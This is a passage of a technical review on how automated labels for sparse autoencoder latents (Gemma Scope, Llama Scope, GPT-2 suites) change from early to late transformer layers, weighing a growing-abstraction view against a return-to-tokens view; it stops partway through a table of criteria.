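# How automated labels for dictionary latents change from early to late transformer layers

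## Layers, latents and how labels are written and scored

A transformer language model processes text through a stack of layers, which pass along vectors that people can't interpret by looking at them. To try to make these vectors readable, researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a short list of active units out of many thousands. Each unit is a *latent*, which ideally stands for one concept, and the latents one autoencoder learns at one place in a model form a *dictionary*. Researchers then give a second language model passages where a latent is active, and it writes a short description of the latent, called a *label*.

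Several groups have released dictionaries for every layer of an open model, so anyone can compare labels across layers. Labels for latents in early layers often name a word or a point of syntax, while those in later layers more often name a topic, an entity or the word the model is about to produce. Researchers disagree about how regular this change is and how much of it comes from the labelling method.

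### What a layer does

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A matrix called the *embedding* turns each token into a vector of fixed length, which is 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

A layer, or block, has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP, an ordinary feed-forward network, then works on each position separately. If $x_\ell$ is the stream after $\ell$ blocks, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the two parts of block $\ell$ contribute, then

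$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

Earlier layers affect later ones only through the residual stream, and any single layer usually contributes a small fraction of it, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gemma Scope*. Dictionaries at layers 19 and 20 therefore work on much the same activations, so we should expect them to share many concepts.

After the last block, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by a second matrix, the *unembedding*. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix, transposed, for embedding and unembedding, while Llama 3.1 has two separate ones. In both models, the stream starts by encoding the token the model has just read and must end by encoding the next one, but in the layers between it has no fixed meaning in tokens.

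### From a vector to a list of latents

A sparse autoencoder takes the vector $x$ from one place in the model, encodes it as a list of activations $f$, and decodes that list into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The list is much longer than the vector. In Gemma 2 9B, the stream has 3,584 numbers per position, and the smallest dictionaries for it have 16,384 latents. The function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. In the versions that *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) labelled, between 32 and 69 latents were active on an average token, depending on the layer. The decoder then adds up the active latents' directions, each weighted by how active its latent is.

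Suites differ in how they get the zeros. The oldest method, ReLU, zeroes negative values and adds a training penalty on the total activation. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and drops the rest. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$, learned in training, and zeroes whatever falls below it:

$$\sigma(z) = z \odot H(z-\theta),$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. A JumpReLU dictionary can thus use more latents on one token than on another, while TopK in its plain form always uses the same number. For Gemma Scope the training loss is

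$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_0 ,$$

the reconstruction error plus a charge $\lambda$ for every active latent.

This loss rewards only accuracy and sparsity, so a latent need not stand for a concept that a person could name. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object to the common assumption that every latent does. They treat a latent as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector reads from the stream and determines whether the latent switches on, and the decoder vector is what the latent writes back. Multiplying the encoder vector by the embedding lists the input tokens that tend to switch the latent on, and multiplying the decoder vector by the unembedding (after normalisation) lists the output tokens that the latent promotes. A latent tied to one word or word form on either list is a *token-bound latent*. Some latents are not tied to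 a token on either list, and Liu and Deng look for their role in steering the next layer's attention.

### The suites

A *suite* is a released collection of dictionaries that covers every layer of a model. Joseph Bloom released an early one in February 2024 with the post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. He trained its 12 dictionaries, each with 24,576 latents, on 300 million tokens of web text. The average number of active latents per token rises from about 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries with their labels and example passages, still carries the suite and lists it on its *GPT2-Small* page with later releases for the same model, the newest from November 2026.

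For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained dictionaries on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million latents in total, and the project used over a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3. Most work on how labels change with depth uses the residual-stream dictionaries.

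He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, did the same for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained 256 dictionaries, covering 32 layers, four sites per layer and two widths. The dictionaries for the fourth site are a variant that predicts the MLP's output from its input. They trained with TopK and then converted the dictionaries to use a threshold, so that $k$ latents fire on average but the number can vary from token to token. The labels are searchable on Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope* page.

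Two newer suites cover more recent models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends the Google series to five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and their chat-tuned versions. Google still offers the original suite for work on Gemma 2. *Qwen-Scope* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) provides 14 groups of residual-stream dictionaries for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Most published results on labels and depth still come from the three older suites.

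| Suite | Models (layers) | Latents per dictionary, all layers | Sparsity method | Numbering and reading point of residual dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small set | GPT-2 Small (12) | 24,576 | ReLU | From 0, before the block |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B (26), 9B (42) | 16K and 65K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B) | JumpReLU | From 0, after the block |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 32K and 128K | TopK, then threshold | After the block |
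| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16K and 256K | JumpReLU | From 0, after the block |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen models (24 to 64) | 32K to 128K | TopK | From 1 |

### "Layer 0" is not one place

Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small Residual Stream 0-RES-JB* page gives the reading point of Bloom's first dictionary as "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre", which is the stream as it enters the first block, before any attention has run. The vector there holds only the token's identity and its position in the text, so a latent in that dictionary can respond only to those. A label such as "the word *bank* in a financial context" would therefore have to be wrong.

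In Gemma Scope, layer 0 is the stream after the first block. Attention has already brought in information from earlier words, so a latent there can depend on context. Llama Scope also reads after the block. Dictionaries for the same model can follow different conventions. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI published an analysis of a different set of GPT-2 dictionaries, whose layer 0 is the stream after the first block.

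This affects claims about depth. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for latents that fire on one word and its variants, and found that 91% of those in GPT-2 Small are in layer 0. They connect this with attention not yet having mixed the positions. Comparing that 91% with a figure for layer 0 of Gemma Scope would mean comparing a dictionary of bare tokens with a dictionary of tokens in context. The last layers are mismatched too. If Bloom's convention holds throughout, the GPT-2 Small dictionary for layer 11 reads the stream before the twelfth and last block, so it misses whatever that block does to prepare the output.

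Raw layer numbers can also mislead because models have different numbers of layers. Layer 10 is close to the end of GPT-2 Small but less than a quarter of the way through Gemma 2 9B. *Relative depth*, a layer's position as a fraction of the total number of layers, gives a fairer comparison. McDougall and colleagues used it to place extra dictionaries about 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the way through each model, so layer 15 of the smallest Gemma 3 model corresponds to layer 53 of the largest. For the earliest layers, it is safer to count blocks, because the first attention step comes in the first block whether a model has 12 blocks or 64.

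### One latent, from text to label

Paulo and colleagues built the labelling pipeline that much of the later work uses or adapts. One of their examples is latent 209 in the 131,000-latent dictionary for layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, about a fifth of the way up the model.

The labeling process starts by running the model over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recording where each latent fires. In the wide Gemma dictionaries, about 30% of latents fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired, which leaves little or nothing to label. The passages where latent 209 fired mention a buffer zone between Syria and Jordan, a buffet, Civil War buffs, the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon and the television character Buffy. Most of them share the letters "buff" and little else, though one is about cushioning a blow.

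A language model called the *explainer*, in this case Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, then writes the label. It gets 40 passages of 32 tokens each and an instruction to describe concisely what they have in common. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after each passage gives their strengths. Labeling a million latents this way costs about $200. Because the passages are short, Paulo and colleagues expect poor labels for latents that depend on a longer stretch of text. The explainer also gets no information about what the latent makes the model produce, which matters for an *output latent*, best described by its effect on the next words. They found one at layer 32 of the same model that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, and the texts that activate it have no simple description.

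The choice of the 40 passages can change the label completely. With passages from the whole range of activation strengths, the label for latent 209 covered buffers, zones and cushions, as well as "buff" and "Buffy". The label based on only the strongest passages described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, but it predicted the latent's behaviour less well. For latent 293 at layer 32, the strongest passages gave a clear label about food and leftovers, which was far more accurate than the vague label about words near prepositions and articles that came from the whole range. Latent 293 could therefore be counted under syntax or under topics, depending on how the passages were sampled. Comparisons of labels between early and late layers need to keep the sampling setting fixed.

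In the last stage, a language model called the *scorer* tests the label. It gets the label and a new set of passages, and predicts where the latent is active. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages that activate the latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not.

### Three scores

In **detection** scoring, the scorer reads the label and a batch of whole passages and tries to pick out the passages that activate the latent. The detection score is its accuracy. Guessing gives 0.5, and random labels had a median score of 0.51.

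In **fuzzing**, every passage has some tokens highlighted, and the scorer uses the label to judge whether they are the tokens that activate the latent. The fuzzing score is the scorer's accuracy. Chance is again 0.5, and random labels have a median score of 0.51.

In simulation scoring, the scorer uses the label to predict how active the latent is at each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. The chance score is zero, and random labels scored −0.02.

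Labels that Llama 3.1 70B wrote for the wide Gemma dictionaries had median scores of 0.74 on detection, 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.29 on simulation. Human-written labels scored about the same on detection (0.74) and fuzzing (0.75), and higher on simulation (0.36). A dictionary with random, untrained weights reached 0.54 on detection and 0.55 on fuzzing, so the usable range on these two measures is narrow. A difference of 0.05 in detection between two layers is a quarter of the gap between the random dictionary and the median for the Gemma dictionaries.

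Large collections of labels mostly come with detection and fuzzing scores because these cost less than simulation. Scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. The three methods score labels on different qualities, so the choice of method can favour one kind of concept over another.

Paulo and colleagues published their labels through Neuronpedia. Their Gemma labels are for Gemma Scope dictionaries, but their Llama labels are for dictionaries of 262,000 latents that the team trained itself. Their scores for Llama 3.1 8B are therefore not scores for Llama Scope.

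### What is in dispute

One view is that labels grow steadily more abstract with depth. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found a similar trend in a model of medical records, where 45.7% of latents at layer 0 responded to a single type of token and the average latent at layer 6 responded to about 30 types. Liu and Deng's weight measurements on Gemma 2 suggest instead that labels should return to single tokens near the output, since token-aligned latents are common in the first layers, rarer in the middle and common again at the end. Others doubt that there is one pattern, because the mix of latents at a given depth depends on the dictionary and the labelling method. For example, Cho and colleagues found single-word latents 46 times as common in Gemma Scope as in Llama Scope, on models of similar size.

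## The view that labels grow more abstract with depth

On this view, a model builds up the meaning of a text in stages, and the labels reflect those stages. Labels in early layers name words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Labels in later layers describe phrases and grammatical patterns, and those in the last layers describe topics, entities or how the parts of a passage relate to each other.

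The transformer architecture gives good reason to expect labels to grow more abstract with depth. Context comes in only through attention, so what a latent can respond to depends on how many attention layers come before it. Abstract concepts need some depth because detecting them takes several steps. For example, the model has to work out what each of two sentences claims before it can detect that they contradict each other.

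Word-level latents don't need to disappear in later layers, though, because the residual stream can carry information about the words that far. The view therefore includes two separate predictions, that abstract latents become more common with depth and that word-level latents become rarer.

### Earlier evidence from BERT and feed-forward layers

The idea is older than dictionaries of latents. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for it in BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. Older language software often worked as a pipeline, in which one program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and so on. Tenney and colleagues used probes, small classifiers trained to read one kind of information from a model's internal vectors, to find where in BERT the information for each step sits.

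The steps appeared in the same order as in the pipeline: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). This order holds on average, but Tenney and colleagues found that on individual sentences BERT can delay an ambiguous low-level decision, or revise it once higher-level information is available.

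Probes only find what researchers train them to find, so this result can't show what the model's own units stand for. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, came closer to labelling, because they started from the units. They treated the feed-forward part of a layer (the MLP) as a memory:

$$m = f(x K^{\top}), \qquad \text{output} = m V .$$

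Each row of $K$ is a key, which the layer compares with the incoming vector $x$. A better match makes the corresponding entry of $m$ larger, so the layer adds more of the corresponding row of $V$, called a value, to its output. Geva and colleagues proposed that a key detects a pattern in the input and its value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

Human annotators then described the patterns in the text that triggered the keys. They found mostly shallow patterns in the lower layers and semantic ones in the upper layers. The claim about labels developed directly from this finding, with an automated explainer replacing the annotators. However, the finding covers only the input side of each unit. A key can respond to an abstract pattern while its value promotes one particular word. The rival view, that labels return to single tokens in late layers, is based on these promoted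 words.

### A grammar for labels

Abstraction is hard to measure in free-text labels because an explainer can describe the same latent plainly one time and elaborately the next. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free text with a small formal language modelled on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. They built the language by going through thousands of latents on Neuronpedia and adding a component whenever they met a recurring pattern it couldn't yet express.

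| Component | What it matches | Example | Matching text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol color:]` | "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` | "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Any word or phrase from a conceptual domain | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" |
| Context | Another component, but only in a given setting | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |

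Components can follow each other, so `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches a time followed by "p.m." A vertical bar separates alternatives, and a question mark makes a component optional.

One of their examples shows why this helps. A free-text label for one latent begins "The presence of the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference" and later mentions events. Someone sorting labels by topic might file it under dates or history. The semantic regex for the same latent is `[:symbol 54:]`. If the regex is right, the latent responds to the two digits, and years and events are just contexts where those digits tend to appear.

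Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a regex for each of 1,000 latents per layer in three sets of residual-stream dictionaries: Bloom's for GPT-2 Small and the 16K and 65K versions of Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B. In all three, the average number of components per regex rose with depth. Single-component regexes became less common, and sequences and alternatives mostly replaced them. The components in later layers also included fewer lexemes and more fields.

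The shift from lexemes to fields is the better evidence for growing abstraction, since a field is by definition a category of meaning. The number of components is harder to interpret, because a long regex can describe either a precise, complicated concept or a latent that represents no particular concept. Boggust and colleagues give an example of the second kind, with a long list of alternatives that includes "by", an opening bracket, "last" and "then". If later layers have more latents like that, the average number of components rises without any gain in abstraction.

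Part of the trend in GPT-2 Small also comes from its layer 0 dictionary of bare tokens, where any accurate regex has to be simple. The Gemma suite shows the same trend without such a dictionary, so it is more convincing evidence.

The regexes are somewhat less accurate than good free-text labels. With the 16K Gemma dictionaries, they averaged 0.79 on detection and 0.77 on fuzzing, while free-text labels from a prompt based on Paulo and colleagues' pipeline averaged 0.86 on both. The regexes are shorter, however, with a median of 41 characters instead of 139. Their wording also varies less at random, which makes layers easier to compare. When Boggust and colleagues described the same latent five times from different samples of text, they got identical regexes 33.6% of the time but never got identical free-text labels.

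GPT-4o-mini was given only the ten strongest examples for each latent. Strong examples can make a latent look more conceptual than it is, as they did for the "buff" latent in Gemma 2 9B. This would produce a false trend only if it happened more in later layers. That is possible, but nobody has shown it for these regexes.

Even in this study, word-level latents don't disappear. Two latents in different layers of Gemma 2 2B respond to the word "Advertisement" and get the same regex, `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. Their free-text labels differ, and one, "advertisement markers", sounds slightly more abstract.

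### Labels can sound more abstract than the latents are

The same problem shows up in a sample of ordinary labels. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, drew 25 labels at random from the 16K dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, five at each of five layers. Grindrod is a philosopher and was asking whether word meanings could be built out of latents, but the sample also works as an illustration of depth. These are two labels from each layer:

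| Layer (of 0 to 25) | Label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | references to salt in various contexts | references to roofs or roofing materials |
| 5 | occurrences of the "namespace" keyword in code | terms related to sports injuries and their consequences |
| 12 | structured comments and annotations in code documentation | references to health-related issues and diseases |
| 20 | descriptions of visual attention or focus | legal case information and citations |
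| 25 | technical terms and descriptions related to video compression standards | references to military campaigns and territorial control |

The layer 0 latent labeled "references to salt" probably responds to the word "salt", since it would be surprising if a latent could detect a passage's topic after one block. The explainer probably chose that wording because people describe what a set of passages has in common that way. As a semantic regex, the label might be just `[:symbol salt:]`. The layer 0 labels look more abstract than the layer 5 label that names a keyword, but only if they are taken literally as describing topics.

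The labels at layer 25 are different, because a latent could not recognise video compression standards or territorial control in general from any single word. Passages on these subjects use many different words, so if the labels are right, the latents respond to something the words share. The sample therefore fits the view, mainly because the topics get harder to detect from one word and less because labels move from words to topics. Five labels per layer are too few to measure this change.

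### Counting categories in GPT-2 XL

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give the most detailed numbers in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*. They wanted to know why the middle layers of language models best predict brain activity in people listening to stories, so they trained their own dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on every fourth layer of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL.

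For each latent, GPT-4 received the 20 tokens that activated it most, each with five tokens of surrounding text, then wrote a short description and picked a category. A latent is lexical if it responds to the surface form of words, syntactic if it responds to their grammatical role, and semantic if its tokens share an aspect of meaning. Examples from layer 24 are a lexical latent for endings such as "-ment" and "-ness", a syntactic one for relative pronouns, and a semantic one for emotional states.

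The prediction category depends on a tuned lens, which turns the vector at a middle layer into a guess about the next token. A latent goes in this category if its activation has a correlation above 0.5 with the entropy (uncertainty) of that guess.

| Layer of GPT-2 XL | Relative depth | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Prediction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55% | 22% | 8% | 5% | 10% |
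| 8 | 17% | 38% | 27% | 18% | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 33% | 17% | 24% | 35% | 15% | 9% |
| 24 | 50% | 11% | 22% | 41% | 18% | 8% |
| 32 | 67% | 7% | 19% | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| 44 | 92% | 5% | 13% | 22% | 37% | 23% |

In the first half of the model, these numbers fit the view closely. Lexical latents are most common at layer 0, syntactic ones at layer 8 and semantic ones at layer 24, which is the order Tenney and colleagues found in BERT. The change is also gradual. For 72% of the latents at layer 24, Guo and colleagues found a latent at layer 20 with a similar decoder vector (a cosine similarity above 0.5).

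The second half of the layers is a problem for this view, because the share of semantic latents drops from 41% to 22%, which is lower than at layer 12. Lexical latents keep getting rarer all the way up, as predicted, but near the end mostly prediction latents and latents that fit no category take their place.

A supporter of the view could reply that many prediction latents are abstract. Guo and colleagues' examples for this category at layer 24 include "In conclusion", "As a result" and "For example". These are discourse markers, which should appear in later layers if the view is right, and the scheme has no separate category for discourse. The definition of a prediction latent allows this reading because it covers only how confident the model's next-token prediction is, not which token the latent promotes.

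The reply is only partly right. At layer 24, moving the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the share of prediction latents from 24% to 11%, but raises the share of semantic latents only from 37% to 44%. If moving the cutoff has about the same effect in later layers, it can't account for a drop of 19 points. The growth of the "other" category is also evidence against steady progress towards clear, abstract concepts, though five tokens of context on each side may be too few to recognise a concept that depends on a whole paragraph.

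Two graduate students checked 500 latents per layer and disagreed with the categories 14% of the time. The most common disagreement was over whether a latent was semantic or prediction. They agreed more often on lexical and syntactic latents, so the numbers for the first half of the model are probably more reliable.

### Language-specific latents in Llama 3.2 1B

Work on multilingual models gives the clearest descriptions of the upper end of the scale, where discourse is supposed to appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) studied the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. They used EleutherAI's dictionaries for the output of each feed-forward network, with about 131,000 latents per layer, to look for latents that belong to one of 15 languages.

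These latents were selected for being specific to one language, not sampled at random. Each had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples for one language. In every other language, its activation probability had to be less than half its highest. Of about two million latents, 540 met these criteria, most of them in the middle and late layers. GPT-4.1 labeled each latent from its 40 strongest examples, and the labels' median scores were 0.75 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing.

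Andrylie and colleagues report the same progression across languages. Labels in early layers describe word stems, endings, function words and punctuation. Labels in the middle layers describe phrases and clauses, and those in the deepest layers describe sentence structure, discourse and the flow of conversation. The Spanish labels follow the lower end of this progression, with word endings and stems at layers 2, 3 and 5, and phrase structure at layers 11 and 13.

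For English, the paper traces the latents active on one sentence about a musician. The latents in layers 0 to 2 responded to commas and to words such as "has", "the" and "of". Those in layers 4 to 8 responded to phrases and common word combinations. Those at layer 15, the last layer, were active across nearly the whole sentence. Two English latents at layer 15 have labels about style. One label covers conversation and storytelling, and the other covers formal or factual writing.

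This progression matches the view, but it may be less clear-cut than it looks. Andrylie and colleagues point out that many concepts from earlier layers are still present in later ones, and that they chose to describe what is new at each depth. Their summary therefore supports the prediction that abstract latents appear, but it can't support the prediction that word-level latents become rarer.

A label can also be broad without being abstract. The label for the formal-writing latent lists numbers, dates, conjunctions, prepositions, punctuation and proper nouns as examples of "structural elements". Much of that list could describe a set of latents from layers 0 to 2. When a latent is active on most of a sentence, the explainer has few inactive tokens to compare with the active ones, and a broad phrase about style is a natural way to summarize them. The latent may track formal style, but the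 label alone isn't enough to show that.

Some of the examples also come earlier than the view suggests. A latent for the word "Thailand" in Thai appears at layer 5, and one for "Brazil" in Portuguese at layer 7. A latent related to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, a fairly sophisticated cultural concept, appears at layer 10. The first two are easy to explain because country names can be recognised from the word, but they show that "entity" is a poor marker of depth, since an entity latent can be as simple as a latent for one word.

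### ScopeSAE's test

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, report a result that seems to contradict the view. Instead of training one dictionary per layer, they trained a single dictionary of 16,384 latents on vectors from nine layers of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. For each token, they took the vector from the layer that mattered most to the model's next prediction. They scored each layer with

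$$s_\ell = \langle \nabla_{h_\ell} J,\; h_\ell \rangle ,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $J$ is the log-probability the model gives to the actual next token. The gradient shows how $J$ responds to small changes in $h_\ell$, so the score estimates how far $J$ would fall if the vector were zero. They put the scores for the nine layers on a common scale and picked the highest.

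This records which layers each latent draws on. GPT-4o sorted 100 latents into four types by what triggers them, and Zeng and colleagues counted the layers selected for the tokens that most strongly activated each type.

| What triggers the latent | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| A semantic concept across different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
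| A contextual or discourse pattern | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Single tokens, syntax or noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |

This is nearly the reverse of what the view predicts. Latents for meaning and discourse draw mostly on the lowest layers in the table, while latents for tokens and syntax tend to draw on the highest. The method's overall distribution of layer choices doesn't explain this either. Across all tokens, it chose layers 3 to 5 about 37% of the time, half the rate for semantic latents.

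Zeng and colleagues don't take this as evidence against the usual account of what layers encode. They argue that the layer that matters most for predicting a token needn't be the layer where a concept is most strongly represented. That's a fair point about the percentages, but the table still shows at least that many semantic concepts are available by layers 3 to 5. The dictionary could learn a semantic latent from those layers only if the vectors there already carried the information.

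How surprising this is depends on what counts as semantic. One of the semantic latents responds to "impose", "imposed", "imposition" and "enforce", and draws on layer 3 for 41 of 42 tokens. A latent for comparisons responds to words like "than" and "compared", also at layer 3. Another, for contrasts, responds to "but", "however" and "yet" at layer 6. GPT-4o reasonably classed the last two as contextual or discourse patterns, but a model can recognise them from a short list of words, without following an argument.

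The numbers are also based on few latents. When Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 100 latents, GPT-4o put only 6% in the discourse category. If the latents in the table have a similar mix, the discourse row depends on about six of them. Since 87% of latents draw on only one layer, one latent can change that row by many points.

The results for word-level latents are harder to reconcile with the view. A latent for the word "free", in phrases such as "free market", draws on layer 11 for all 64 of its tokens. One for the day of the month in dates draws on layer 10 for 47 of 49. Layer 11 is about three quarters of the way up the model. At a similar depth in GPT-2 XL, Guo and colleagues classed just 6% of latents as lexical. Zeng and colleagues selected vectors for their effect on the next token, which may favour word-level information that the model is about to use.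 Still, these latents show that word-level concepts can persist well into the upper half of a model.

The two studies are easier to reconcile on semantic latents, because the layers that ScopeSAE calls shallow, 3 to 5 of 16, are already roughly a quarter to a third of the way up the model. Zeng and colleagues left out everything below layer 3 and above layer 11. In GPT-2 XL, the share of semantic latents rises by 33 percentage points between the first layer and the middle, and 27 of those points come in the first third of the model. If the share changes at a similar rate with depth in Llama 3.2 1B, most of the shift from words to meanings is over by the layers that ScopeSAE calls shallow.

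## The view that labels return to single tokens near the output

In Guo and colleagues' counts for GPT-2 XL, prediction latents overtake semantic ones near the output. This does not fit well with a steady rise in abstraction, but a second view predicts it. On this view, early latents respond to the tokens the model has just read, late latents help determine the token it is about to produce, and the latents in between depend on context and meaning. The link between latents and particular words should then follow a U-shape over depth, weakest in the middle layers.

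The best argument for this view is that the residual stream is closely tied to tokens at both ends of the model. It starts out as little more than the current token, and after the last block only the unembedding remains, so a latent at that point can affect the output only by raising or lowering token scores. One of Grindrod's labels for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B is about military campaigns. That latent may well respond to the topic, but it can only change which tokens are likely to come next.

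This argument doesn't show that labels return to single tokens, because the military latent could make a hundred words slightly more likely. Supporting the view also requires evidence that late latents concentrate their effect on one word or a few forms of it.

### From neurons to stages

The idea predates the suites. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. They trained models with an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret, then browsed the neurons of models with 16 to 64 layers.

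Many early neurons combined tokens into words. One fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending", which the tokenizer splits into two tokens. Three others fire on the word "die", each in a different language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans). Neurons in the middle layers were more abstract, such as one that fires on numbers only when they count people. Late neurons often split words back into tokens. One in the last layer fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers". Another fires on "n" and makes "app" more likely, as in "nappies".

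Elhage and colleagues described early layers as de-tokenizing and late layers as re-tokenizing. They called this account very preliminary, which is fair, since it came from open-ended browsing that they didn't try to make systematic.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how such neurons are distributed across layers. They studied 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and proposed four stages of processing: joining tokens into words and entities, building features, turning features into predictions, and sharpening the prediction. A probe for word sense, which has to distinguish a riverbank from a bank that holds money, works best in the middle layers. Lad and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at every layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The prediction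 stays very uncertain until about the midpoint, then becomes more certain.

Prediction neurons, whose output weights strongly favour a few tokens, start to appear at about the same depth. They are most common about 85% of the way through the network. Their number then falls, and in the last few layers they are outnumbered by suppression neurons, which make particular tokens less likely. A unit that suppresses one word still has a token-specific effect on the output, but the text it activates on would be a poor guide to that effect, because the suppressed word usually doesn't appear there.

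Even in the strongest Phi models, just under 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons, and GPT-2 has a fifth to an eighth of that density. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer can carry out several stages. Dictionaries might give a clearer picture than neurons, since a single neuron often responds to unrelated concepts.

### Two token lists for every latent

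Liu and Deng test the idea on latents, using the weights of the dictionary and the model without any text. Write $r_i$ for the encoder vector of latent $i$ and $w_i$ for its decoder vector. Since the stream is the embedding $E_t$ of the current token $t$ plus whatever the blocks have added, the encoder computes

$$r_i \cdot x_\ell = r_i \cdot E_t + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} r_i \cdot (a_j + m_j) ,$$

and the latent fires if this sum, plus a bias, is large enough. The first term depends only on the token. Computing it for the whole vocabulary at once gives the input list, the tokens that tend to switch the latent on:

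$$\text{in}_i = W_E\, r_i ,$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix with one row per token. The other terms carry the context, and the list ignores them. It is therefore a better guide in early layers, where the blocks have added little, than in late ones.

On the output side, a latent that fires with strength $f_i$ contributes $f_i w_i$ to the stream. If later layers left that contribution alone, it would reach the unembedding and change the token scores in proportion to

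$$\text{out}_i = W_U\, N(w_i) ,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding, again with one row per token, and $N$ is the final normalisation. The model really normalises the whole stream at once, so applying $N$ to one latent is an approximation. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 it is fairly harmless, because the normalisation rescales the vector's length and applies a fixed factor to each dimension. The approximation can make all the scores too large or too small, but it leaves the order of the tokens unchanged.

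The output list is most reliable in late layers. Bloom and Lin (2024) used it on GPT-2 Small in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, and warned that a latent's direct effect on the token scores isn't its whole effect. A middle-layer latent may represent a word in a form that the unembedding can use only after a later layer converts it. This could explain some of any rise in output alignment towards the end, even if late latents represent words no more than middle ones do.

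### What "semantic" means in these results

Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its input or output list concentrates on a coherent cluster of tokens. "Token-aligned" is a better name, because their definition is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning of "semantic" and of Guo and colleagues' category with the same name. For example, a latent for forms of "your" passes their test, but one that fires on any description of grief, whatever the wording, would probably fail.

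A latent has to meet three criteria, which Liu and Deng chose from 23 candidates because they overlap only moderately. Spelling similarity is calculated for each pair of the top ten tokens. It is 1 minus the ratio of the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other to the length of the longer token. "Your" and "your" differ by one edit in four characters, so they score 0.75. Cosine similarity is the average similarity between the embeddings of the top ten tokens, so it shows whether the model represents them alike. Entropy measures how evenly the scores of the top 100 tokens are spread after a softmax turns the scores into proportions, and it is low when one or a few tokens dominate.

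None of the three has a natural cutoff. For the output list, Liu and Deng used the median at a layer about two thirds of the way up each model, then kept those values for every other layer. These are the cutoffs for Gemma 2 9B, with two latents from layer 27 that pass:

| Criterion | Cutoff | Latent 7099 | Latent 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling similarity | above 0.195 | 0.358 | 0.315 |
| Cosine similarity | above 0.332 | 0.360 | 0.424 |
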